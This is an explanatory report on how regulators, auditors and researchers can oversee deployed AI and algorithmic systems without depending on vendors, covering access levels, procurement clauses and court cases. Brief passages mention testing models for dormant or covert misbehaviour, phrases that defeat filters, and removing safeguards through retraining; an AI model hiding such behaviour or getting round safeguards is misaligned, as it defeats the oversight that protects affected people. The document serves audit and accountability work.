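# Independent oversight of AI systems without relying on the vendor

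## Who controls access to a deployed AI system

Independent oversight of an AI system means that someone other than the company that built it checks what it does and reports the result. Regulators, courts, public auditors and academic researchers attempt this for systems ranging from fraud detectors in welfare offices to the general-purpose language models behind much everyday software. Most of these systems run on machines that inspectors cannot access, and the vendor (the company that makes or sells the system) usually decides how much of the system anyone else sees. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists lack of access to a system's components among the chief barriers named in public comments on AI accountability.

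A regulator that wants to know whether a deployed model does what its maker says must usually ask several parties, because none of them has all the evidence. For example, a benefits agency might use a language model to read claims and flag some for a fraud check. The agency pays a vendor to use the model, and the vendor runs it on machines rented from a cloud company.

### The parties and what each holds

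| Party | In the invented case | What it holds | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The vendor, which trained the model | Weights, code, filters, training data, its own test results, logs of requests | What happened to claimants afterwards |
| Deployer | The benefits agency | Case files, its own instructions to the model, complaints, appeal results | How the model works, or when it changed |
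| Compute provider | The cloud company | Records of which machines the vendor rented, when, and how heavily it used them | Whether the model's advice was right |
| Chip maker | The manufacturer of the processors | Hardware designs, and keys that let a chip sign statements about the code it has loaded | Anything about claims or claimants |
| User | Caseworkers, and the claimants whose cases they handle | Their own inputs, screens and decision letters | Whether their case is typical |
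| Auditor | An outside examiner | Its test questions and its results | Anything that the other parties keep back |
| Regulator | The public body with the question | Legal powers, and complaints from the public | The facts, until someone supplies them |

A trained model consists of weights, which are learned numbers, and the code that runs them. In the benefits case, the weights fill one very large file, and anyone with that file, the code and suitable machines could run the fraud model without the vendor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the vendor changes a single number in the weights, the hash changes too, so two people can check that they have the same file without showing it to each other. An API is the interface through which outsiders send inputs to a model and receive outputs over a network. The agency's software uses one to send the text of each claim and receive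 a recommendation. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that precedes every request, such as an instruction to flag gaps in a claimant's address history. Filters are separate programs that block or change what enters or leaves the model.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) divides this evidence into upstream information about how the developer built the model and downstream information about what happens in use. Organisations that deploy another company's model rarely have the upstream information, and although they have access to the downstream information, often nobody collects it.

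Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency is a real counterpart to the invented agency. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, an automated system that compared claims with employer filings and federal databases and flagged discrepancies. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud determinations and found that 93% involved no fraud, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). The agency could not answer the auditor's requests for data by itself and relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises. Kalkar and colleagues recount that the agency failed to give the auditor credible, complete and timely data. Still, the 93% figure came from a review of decisions, which can establish how often a system is wrong without access to its software, though the cause of the errors may remain unclear.

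The deployer of an AI system may also block a regulator's access, even if the vendor does not. *Access Denied* (2025) notes that the Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of SyRI, its own welfare-fraud detection algorithm.

### Kinds of access and kinds of audit

With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. It might submit two claims that differ only in the claimant's postcode and compare the recommendations. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to "refer" and "pay" before it answered. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and run the model's internals. It could retrain a copy of the fraud model on a few examples and see whether dormant behaviour appears. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation,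 training data, source code and the developer's own findings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead puts source code and the training procedure under white-box access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Casper and colleagues put more emphasis on the limits of that evidence. An auditor with only black-box access cannot study the filters separately from the model, so a harmless answer may mean that the model is sound or that a filter blocked a bad answer. The two positions are compatible, and a regulator with only API access can still gather useful evidence.

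In an audit, someone other than the team that built a system examines it against stated criteria and reports a finding. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) separates audits by who performs them: the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, or outsiders independent of the developer, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that internal audits can improve a product, but that outsiders trust them less, partly because companies rarely share the results. When a vendor commissions an audit, an outsider examines the system, but the vendor is still the client.

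*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) is an external audit of Uber's pay and pricing algorithms, done without the company's consent by using the legal right of people in the UK and the EU to obtain their own data. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates its case when it contends that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies select. Its description is closer to accurate for the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a four-level scale on which auditors at the lower levels rely more heavily on what the company tells them, and they place the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but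 they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

Independence from the vendor may not be enough either. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define an evaluation as independent when evaluators can choose methods, interpret results and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or the supplier of the testing infrastructure. They also require that evaluators can repeat the tests and sustain the work over time. An auditor who tests the benefits model using free computing time from the cloud company would need to declare a dependence on that company, as well as any on the vendor.

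### Five points at which a vendor can shape an audit

Where the vendor controls the scope, timing, tools or publication of an outsider's work, the access is vendor-mediated. A competent and honest auditor can then report only on what the vendor has allowed it to examine. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the companies that build the most capable models largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. For comparing one method of oversight with another, it helps to break that control into five decisions:

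1. whether the auditor gets access, and on what terms;
2. which model the auditor sees;
3. whether the vendor sees the test questions;
4. what the auditor may publish;
5. who pays.

A method reduces dependence on the vendor to the extent that it removes these decisions from the vendor's control. It may well remove only one of the five.

In the benefits case, the regulator writes first to the agency, which has a contract and an API account. Any deeper access has to come from the vendor, which can refuse, delay, or offer a short supervised visit. Real agreements contain similar terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names four outside organisations that will examine its models from within the company. One is the non-profit laboratory Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions: six weeks, a handful of models,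 staff whom OpenAI must approve, and a right to request more access, which OpenAI may decline. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which lets readers discount the findings accordingly but does not widen the access.

Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, and point to limits on talking with staff. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

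A regulator with access also has to know which system it is testing. The vendor's test account might lead to this month's model while the agency still runs last year's, with a different system prompt and filters. This can happen without bad faith, since vendors update their products all the time. Serving users or auditors a different model from the one named or tested is called model substitution, and it undercuts a claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. The results are faithful to the system that answered, which may not be the one claimants face. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, therefore recommends that evaluators reach a system as its end users do and copy real production conditions.

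For general-purpose models, the choice of which version to test also determines when testing happens. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from the end of training, shortly before release. Apollo Research has an interest in this issue because it tests models for covert misbehaviour and wants deeper access, but its objection still holds, since a test of the finished model cannot reveal what earlier versions did inside the company.

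When the regulator tests a system over an ordinary API, it sends the test questions to the vendor's servers. If it sends 2,000 old claims whose true status it already knows, the vendor may keep all 2,000 in its logs, and a second test with the same claims is much less useful. Casper and colleagues warn that developers with information about a test can change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A vendor might also recognise the regulator's account. The regulator can write new cases each time and send them through the agency's normal account, but it must then establish the right answers for each new set.

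Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may see it in advance and request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version. Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal.

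Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security hole, but in the benefits case, claimants could go on losing payments because of a fault they don't know about while the vendor repairs it.

Developers can also influence evaluators less visibly, through money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that evaluators may have reason to soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), rules out payment that depends on findings, ownership by the AI companies and other significant business with them. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks.

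An evaluator that accepts support in kind from a vendor still depends on it, though less than one that accepts a fee. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests, and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. If the benefits regulator tests on the vendor's free credits, the vendor can end the testing by letting them lapse.

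### Why vendors restrict access

Vendors have real reasons for caution. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper audits, but they accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. Trade secrets are the clearest example. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a rival could use it. The weights are even more valuable, because someone who copies them has the product itself and can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

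Privacy is another reason to restrict access, and it protects the people whose data the system handles rather than the vendor's shareholders. The benefits model's logs, for example, would contain claimants' incomes, addresses and illnesses. Some findings are also dangerous to disclose. A full account of how a model can help with a biological weapon, or of how to get past its filters, would help an attacker as well as a regulator. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models for this reason.

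These reasons justify fewer restrictions than vendors sometimes claim. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep the weights on secure machines, but not to let the vendor read the test questions beforehand. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy it. Privacy is a reason for auditors to be careful about what they publish. *Access Denied* points out that the EU's rules for the largest online platforms require companies to give auditors all relevant data, and apply the privacy safeguards when the results are published. The need to keep weapons knowledge secret has very little bearing on a model that sorts benefit claims. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an impartial authority with binding powers arbitrate disputes over access. A company could object to a request and suggest an alternative, but could not decide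 the matter itself. The Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of the leading AI developers, uses looser language, endorsing third-party assessments "where appropriate". In voluntary arrangements, the company being assessed generally decides when they are appropriate.

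## Purchase contracts that blocked audits of public algorithms, and clauses that prevent it

A public body that buys an AI system can use the purchase contract to set who owns the software, who may examine it and which records the vendor must keep. Many public bodies have signed contracts that left all of this to the vendor, and some learned only in court that they could not inspect a system they were using to dismiss teachers or prosecute drivers.

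### How a contract closes a system

The benefits agency from the earlier example could easily sign away its right to an audit without noticing. If a confidentiality term protecting the vendor's trade secrets covers the scoring method, the agency is not allowed to share that method with an auditor. The contract can let the vendor keep ownership of the code and sometimes the outputs, in which case the agency only licenses its own claimants' fraud scores. The vendor's standard conditions may also forbid customers to test the product or publish the results. If the contract does not mention records, the vendor can overwrite old versions of the model and delete its logs, and nobody can then work out why the system flagged a particular claim.

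Such terms also weaken public records laws, which give people a right to documents that a government holds. An agency that never received the scoring method has no document to release, and even if it had one, records laws commonly exempt trade secrets.

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 records requests in 23 US states about six prediction programs, in fields such as policing, child welfare and teacher evaluation. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the formula and substantial detail about how it was developed. The county owns the tool, which screens reports of child neglect. Brauneis and Goodman blamed the failures elsewhere partly on governments, which had never created the relevant records or had not insisted on disclosure when they bought the software, and partly on contractors, which claimed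 trade secrecy.

The US National Freedom of Information Coalition (NFOIC, 2022) reports that governments often withhold technology contracts, so outsiders may not even be able to read the terms. It cites New Orleans, where the city gave the news site The Lens incomplete and inaccurate records.

### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district knew little more about the algorithm it used to rate teachers than the teachers did. From the 2011–12 school year, it based its ratings partly on EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the method. EVAAS scores teachers by comparing their students' test-score growth with the state average for the same grade or course. Dividing the score by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, gives an index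 that places the teacher in one of five bands. A teacher with a score of −3 and a standard error of 1.5 gets an index of −2, which counts as "below" expectations, while an index of −2.01 counts as "well below".

These bands mattered because student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

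SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and refused to show them to the district or the teachers. The district did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to do so. It turned down requests under the state's records law, saying it did not have the material. In a list of frequently asked questions, the district said it would not recalculate a doubtful score because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again and the new run might change every other teacher's result.

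The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. A contract that only allowed the district to read the source code would therefore probably not have been enough. The court found that nobody could verify one teacher's score without the data behind every teacher's score, because each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' students.

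In May 2017, the court let the teachers proceed with their main claim, that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something such as a job. The court relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. It did not order SAS to reveal anything. The judge wrote that if a public agency makes such decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

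The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and it settled the lawsuit in October 2017. According to the union's announcement, reproduced by the education historian Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. The lawsuit did not establish how many of the scores were wrong.

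### Wisconsin's risk scores

A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) had allowed judges to consider a secret algorithm in criminal sentencing. The state's corrections department had chosen COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend, for statewide use in 2012. Its developer, Northpointe, does not disclose how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores. COMPAS rated a defendant named Eric Loomis as high risk, and he argued that he could not check the accuracy of information that had influenced his sentence.

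All seven justices ruled against Loomis, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could dispute its scores. He could also check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, such as how many times the police had arrested him. This lets a defendant correct a wrong arrest count, but it doesn't help him find out whether the formula gives arrests too much weight.

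The justices did add limits, including that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. This is an important difference from the Houston case, where the Texas court found it implausible that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score the district itself used to define an ineffective teacher.

Wisconsin could find out how well COMPAS worked without Northpointe's code by comparing the scores with later criminal records. New York's criminal justice agency did this in a 2012 study that found satisfactory predictive accuracy. ProPublica journalists made a similar comparison from outside government, using records from Florida. Four years after choosing the tool, Wisconsin had not completed a statistical validation for its own population.

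Results from another state are a poor substitute for a local study. The court cites a 2007 study for California's prison department that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. A purchase contract can require a local study of this kind before the tool goes into use, regardless of who owns the code.

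### Minnesota's breath-test code

Minnesota had a better contract, although the contract never used the words "source code". The dispute was over the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a machine that measures alcohol in a driver's breath. It contains no AI, but the state faced the same problem as the buyer of a secret algorithm, because people were losing their licences on evidence from software that only the manufacturer, CMI of Kentucky, could read.

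CMI won the contract in about January 1997, and two terms of the state's tender mattered a decade later. *Minnesota Court Orders Release of Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* (2007), a post by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, records that one term gave the state ownership of copyrightable material arising from the contract. In the other, CMI agreed to give defence lawyers the information needed to comply with a court order.

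In 2006, a driver, Dale Underdahl, asked for the breathalyzer's source code. The state resisted, arguing that it did not possess or fully own the code and that CMI would not hand it over, according to *Intoxilyzers*, a page on former state attorney general Swanson's website. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected the state's position in 2007. It found that CMI had promised to supply the information regardless of who owned the code, and that the state could enforce its contract, according to the ruling as quoted in CNET's *Defendant wins breathalyzer source code* (2007).

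So the state had to sue its supplier, CMI. In March 2008 it claimed that CMI had broken the contract by withholding the code (Justia, 2008). CMI answered that the "information" it had promised was only the operator's manual.

In a second ruling, in April 2009, the court accepted that the code was in the state's "possession or control" because the tender had asserted ownership, as K&L Gates' *State v. Underdahl, 767 N.W.2d 677 (Minn. 2009)* explains. But drivers also had to show how the code might help their defence. MPR News' *Breathalyzer maker agrees to give state access to code* (2009) reports that one driver, Timothy Brunner, had done this and that Underdahl had not.

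CMI and the state settled that summer. A federal judge approved the terms over the objection of the Minnesota Society of Criminal Justice, and wrote that litigants would have "reasonable and, in fact, unprecedented access", according to MPR News' *Judge approves breathalyzer settlement* (2009). Access was still inconvenient. One defence expert travelled to Kentucky and spent six and a half hours with code that fills more than 1,100 printed pages.

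The review had mixed results, which the Minnesota Supreme Court describes in *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings in Implied Consent Matters* (2012). Computer Forensic Services, a company the drivers had hired, concluded that the machines gave valid alcohol readings. But the experts found that one version of the software could reject an adequate breath as a "deficient sample", depending on how hard the person blew. The state's experts said this happened only when someone blew extremely hard. The court upheld a decision that the numerical readings were reliable, but that "deficient sample" reports from that version were not reliable without other evidence. Three justices dissented.

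Access to the code showed that the main allegation against the machine was unfounded, and exposed a fault that routine tests might well have missed. But the final ruling came six years after Underdahl's request, and in that time judges granted requests for the code in more than 4,200 cases. A tender specifying where, when and by whom the source code could be examined would have avoided much of this delay and litigation.

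### Systems that outsiders managed to open

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom working with *Wired*, used freedom of information requests to obtain the entire machine-learning model that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city later took over its development. With the model file, the journalists could run the model themselves, vary one characteristic of a person at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised it. Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, and the journalists published their analysis in 2023.

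BOSCO is a Spanish government program that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a transparency foundation, found that it was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio must be given access to the code. BOSCO applies fixed rules and does not learn from data, so its code shows how it determines eligibility. The code of a machine-learning system reveals much less without the model's weights.

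New York City tried to examine all of its automated decision systems at once. In 2017, council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish their source code. The council instead passed a law that created a task force to make recommendations and did not require the disclosure of proprietary information. In 2019, some task force members complained publicly that the city had not told them which systems it used. The task force published its report that November, with general recommendations but no examination of individual systems.

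A public body that wants its system to be open to inspection has to secure control of the evidence when it buys. Records law worked in Rotterdam and Spain because the public body controlled the software, though in Spain it took a supreme court to enforce the law. In Minnesota, the law on evidence let drivers seek the code, but the state could provide it only because of the rights its tender had secured in the 1990s. The Houston school district neither owned the software nor had a promise of access from SAS, and the court could only stop the district from using the scores. New York's task force had an official mandate but no power to demand anything.

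### What the contract should contain

The most important clause is a right to audit, which should extend to anyone the buyer nominates, such as a university, the state auditor or an expert acting for a claimant. Few school districts or benefits agencies have staff who can examine a statistical model, so a right limited to their own employees is worth little. The clause also has to define what the vendor must provide. After Houston and Minnesota, a careful buyer would list the source code, the weights, the data behind disputed results and whatever else an expert needs to reproduce a score, rather than rely on a word like "information".

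Amsterdam's standard clauses, which the city published in 2020, allow audits without making trade secrets public. The vendor must explain to the city the choices and assumptions behind a system. It must open technical details, such as the code, for an audit but need not publish them. It must also help the city explain individual decisions to the people affected.

The European Commission's model clauses for AI procurement build on Amsterdam's. The March 2025 version has a full set for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter set for the rest. The full set requires suppliers to cooperate with audits by the public body or on its behalf. The clauses are voluntary and leave payment, liability and most questions of intellectual property to the main contract. A town that attached them to a vendor's standard licence would still need to check that the licence did not override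 the rights they grant.

A test environment is a separate copy of the system on which the agency can run its own cases. It should match the live version, including its settings and filters. The contract should forbid the vendor from reading the test cases or using them to adjust the model, so that the agency can reuse them. The vendor usually runs the machines, so the agency can enforce this clause but has no technical guarantee that the vendor follows it.

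Logs should record each input, the output, the time and the exact version of the system. The version mattered in Minnesota, where the court's finding about "deficient sample" reports applied to one release of the software. A driver could not have used that finding without knowing which release had tested him. The full EU clauses require high-risk systems to record events automatically. The buyer should hold a copy of the logs, or at least set how long the vendor keeps them. That period should be no shorter than the time people have to appeal.

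An update can make an audit out of date, so a notice clause requires the vendor to announce changes in advance. The clause is much more useful if the buyer also has time to repeat its tests and the right to keep the old version if the new one fails.

The company that signs the contract may not have built the model. The benefits vendor might license a general-purpose model from a developer and add its own instructions and screens. An audit right against the vendor would then not cover the developer. The usual remedy is a "flow-down" term, which requires the contractor to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, has proposed an AI clause of this type. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the clause's duties would apply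 throughout the supply chain, to developers, operators and service providers with no direct contract with the government.

The contract should also state that the buyer and its auditors may publish their findings. It can give the vendor time to fix a security hole or let it have a specific secret removed, but it should not give the vendor a general right to approve the findings.

Finally, these rights have to survive the end of the contract. Houston dropped SAS in 2016, while teachers were still suing over scores from 2011 to 2015. In Minnesota, the defence expert read the code more than twelve years after the contract was awarded. Some buyers also deposit the code with a third party, in case the vendor closes down or refuses to cooperate.

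### US federal purchasing rules

The federal government has adopted some of these terms, mostly to protect agencies as customers. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-22 in April 2025, and it applies to purchases that agencies put out to tender from October 2025. It calls for contracts that let agencies monitor and evaluate a system throughout the contract period and that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. These terms don't give claimants or outside researchers any right of access.

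Another memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, directs agencies buying large language models to obtain documents such as usage policies and summaries of how the developer built and tested the model. It implements an executive order that instructed agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose weights or other sensitive technical data. Federal policy on language models therefore relies on vendors' own documents about their products.

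The first draft of the GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stronger and was meant for AI capability contracts in general. It would have taken precedence over vendors' commercial licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors. That matters for audits because bans on testing and publication are often in a vendor's standard terms, which nobody negotiates.

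After industry objected, the GSA published a revision on 17 June 2026. PilieroMazza (2026), another law firm, notes that the new text applies only where a large language model processes government data, though the duties in those cases are more detailed. It would presumably not cover a conventional fraud-scoring model like Michigan's. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists three gains for contractors: the government gave up a licence to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", vendors would have a chance to correct a breach before termination for cause, and trade secrets would be exempt from the duty to supply documentation.

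The last of these concessions is the most worrying for oversight. SAS withheld its method from Houston as a trade secret, and a vendor that can decide which documents are trade secrets can do the same to a federal agency. An agency could reduce the risk by separately giving an auditor the right to see the exempt material in confidence, as Amsterdam does.

The clause was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 3 August 2026. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, submitted its comments that day. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reports that the GSA may adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, through a "deviation" (a departure from the standard acquisition regulation), or both.

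### A law that overrides gag clauses

Legislators can also make a restrictive term unenforceable, so that individual buyers don't have to negotiate its removal. The US Congress did this for health-record software. Some vendors had used "gag clauses" to stop hospitals and doctors from discussing faults in their products or sharing screenshots of them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made federal certification conditional on developers not restricting communication about matters such as usability, security and users' experiences. A 2020 federal rule specified the details and barred developers from enforcing conflicting terms in existing contracts.

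The ban works because certification is valuable to vendors. Hospitals that do not use certified software can lose part of their Medicare payments. Developers may still restrict discussion of parts of the product that users do not see, such as source code, except in certain cases, such as reports of safety hazards to government agencies. A hospital is therefore freer to describe how an alert performs on its wards, which is the kind of evidence University of Michigan researchers published in 2021 about a sepsis model from the vendor Epic. But the law gives the hospital no right to see how the alert works.

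No certification scheme of this kind covers most of the AI that public bodies buy. A legislature could instead attach the same condition to public money and void any contract term that stops a public body from testing a system it pays for or publishing the results.

### Whether buyers have the power to insist

The obvious objection to all these clauses is that a small town can't dictate terms to a company with thousands of other customers, and that vendors won't bid. The GSA's experience partly supports this. The GSA is one of the largest buyers in the world, yet it narrowed its clause after vendors complained, and a school district has far less business to offer.

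In Minnesota, however, CMI bid for a contract and supplied about 200 machines even though the state claimed ownership of copyrightable material and a right to information for the courts. CMI later read those terms narrowly, and the state had to sue. A small buyer may find it harder to enforce such terms than to get a vendor to accept them, since it can't afford years of litigation. A right to withhold payment until the vendor cooperates would help, because the vendor would then have to bring the lawsuit.

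The clauses also differ greatly in how much they require a vendor to give up. Giving the buyer ownership of the code is a large concession, because the vendor wants to sell the same product elsewhere. Letting the buyer run tests and publish the results reveals no code, so a refusal gives the buyer some reason to doubt the product. A town with little leverage should first ask for permission to test and publish, along with logs and notice of changes.

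*Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes that agencies weigh vendors' commitments to openness alongside price when comparing bids, and that they make some contracts conditional on an obligation to share data. The essay acknowledges that these approaches have several drawbacks. One likely problem is that scoring openness has no effect where only one company bids. Shared standard terms reduce the cost of drafting, because a town that copies the EU clauses needs less legal advice. Vendors that see the same wording everywhere also have less reason to treat it as unusual.

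If every vendor refuses, the buyer can still decide not to buy. That may be the right decision when the system would help determine someone's job, liberty or income, because the Houston ruling suggests that a US public body may be unable to rely on the system's scores anyway if it cannot let people check them.

Agencies have the least bargaining power when they buy general-purpose models. An agency may buy access through a reseller, on standard terms that neither of them wrote, and the developer would lose little business if the agency left. The agency can still collect some evidence itself by saving every claim it sends, every answer it receives, and the date and model name that came with each answer, and by recording what later happened to the claimant.

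## Testing a deployed system from outside

Outside testers can gather evidence without the vendor's permission. They can query a system through its public interface, open accounts as if they were ordinary users, or ask real users to donate their data. They can also compare a deployer's past decisions with what happened afterwards, or look for traces a system has left on machines its vendor does not own. The vendor has no say over what these testers publish, although it can often close their accounts.

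### Querying the public interface

A tester starts by writing down what counts as a failure, such as flagging a claim that caseworkers have already confirmed to be honest. The tester then chooses a set of inputs, sends them with the settings real users get, and saves each answer with the date and model name. Someone then grades the answers, ideally without knowing which group of claimants each one concerns. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to repeat at least some of the queries.

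Outsiders have found serious flaws by testing deployed systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists examples, including safeguards that fail in less widely used languages and ways to remove safeguards through the vendor's own retraining service.

A single failure proves that the system can fail, but a run without failures only gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of real inputs, and a tester sends it n inputs drawn at random from real use. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is roughly 3/n.

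After 300 queries with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 queries without a failure. A tester who stopped at 10,000 would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures at that rate. Even a system that passes the larger test could still make 100 errors a year at an agency that handles a million claims. These figures assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the upper bound on the failure rate after n queries doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

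### Why the choice of inputs matters more than the number

The 3/n rule holds only if the test inputs resemble real use. Suppose self-employed people make 2% of claims, and the fraud model wrongly flags 5% of those claims and no others. Its overall error rate is then 1 in 1,000. A regulator who invents 30,000 claims, all from people with regular wages, will see no errors and conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, when it is ten times that. Another 30,000 claims of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. A random sample of 30,000 real claims would contain about 600 from self-employed people, and about 30 wrong flags.

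The inputs also have to be independent of one another. If the regulator makes 30,000 claims by changing names and dates in 100 templates, the test may provide little more information than 100 queries would. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the results come from two different systems. The tester may notice this only by running statistical tests of whether the model is still the same.

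Random sampling is a poor way to assess the risk of deliberate misuse, because attackers keep trying until something works and then share it. A phrase that reliably defeats a filter might never appear in 30,000 ordinary requests. Experts who search for such phrases are much more likely to find one, but their success rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter problems.

The benefits regulator's best source of test inputs is probably the agency's own old claims, with names removed and correct outcomes already known. The regulator can take extra claims from small groups and adjust for this when it calculates the overall failure rate. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 among self-employed claimants, it would need about 3,000 of their claims.

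### Test accounts and donated data

Test accounts let outsiders examine a product as the public uses it, including features an API may lack, such as memory of earlier conversations. The tester invents users who differ in one respect, such as age, and gives each a separate account and device so the vendor cannot easily link them. The tester then follows the same script on each account and records the screen.

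In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It also sent 60 such prompts repeatedly through the API and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. This was good evidence that the safeguards could fail. But the group chose the prompts because they were risky, so 53% is not an estimate of how often teenagers receive harmful answers.

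Test accounts suit consumer products better than public services. An outsider who files fake benefit claims may be committing fraud, so testing a benefits system this way requires the agency's agreement.

To collect donated data, the tester recruits consenting users and asks them to export their history or install a program that copies what they see. The tester then removes personal details and looks for patterns across donors. The audit of Uber's pay described earlier used records that drivers had requested from the company. Software developers now use a tool called DataClaw to publish whole sessions with AI coding agents.

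Data donors are volunteers, so people with a grievance or an unusual interest in the product may be overrepresented. The vendor can also interfere. Researchers at New York University collected Facebook advertisements through volunteers' browsers, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing privacy.

### Comparing past decisions with outcomes

To measure accuracy from a deployer's records, an analyst obtains the scores, decides which later event will count as the truth, matches each person's score to that event, and calculates how often the system was wrong for each group.

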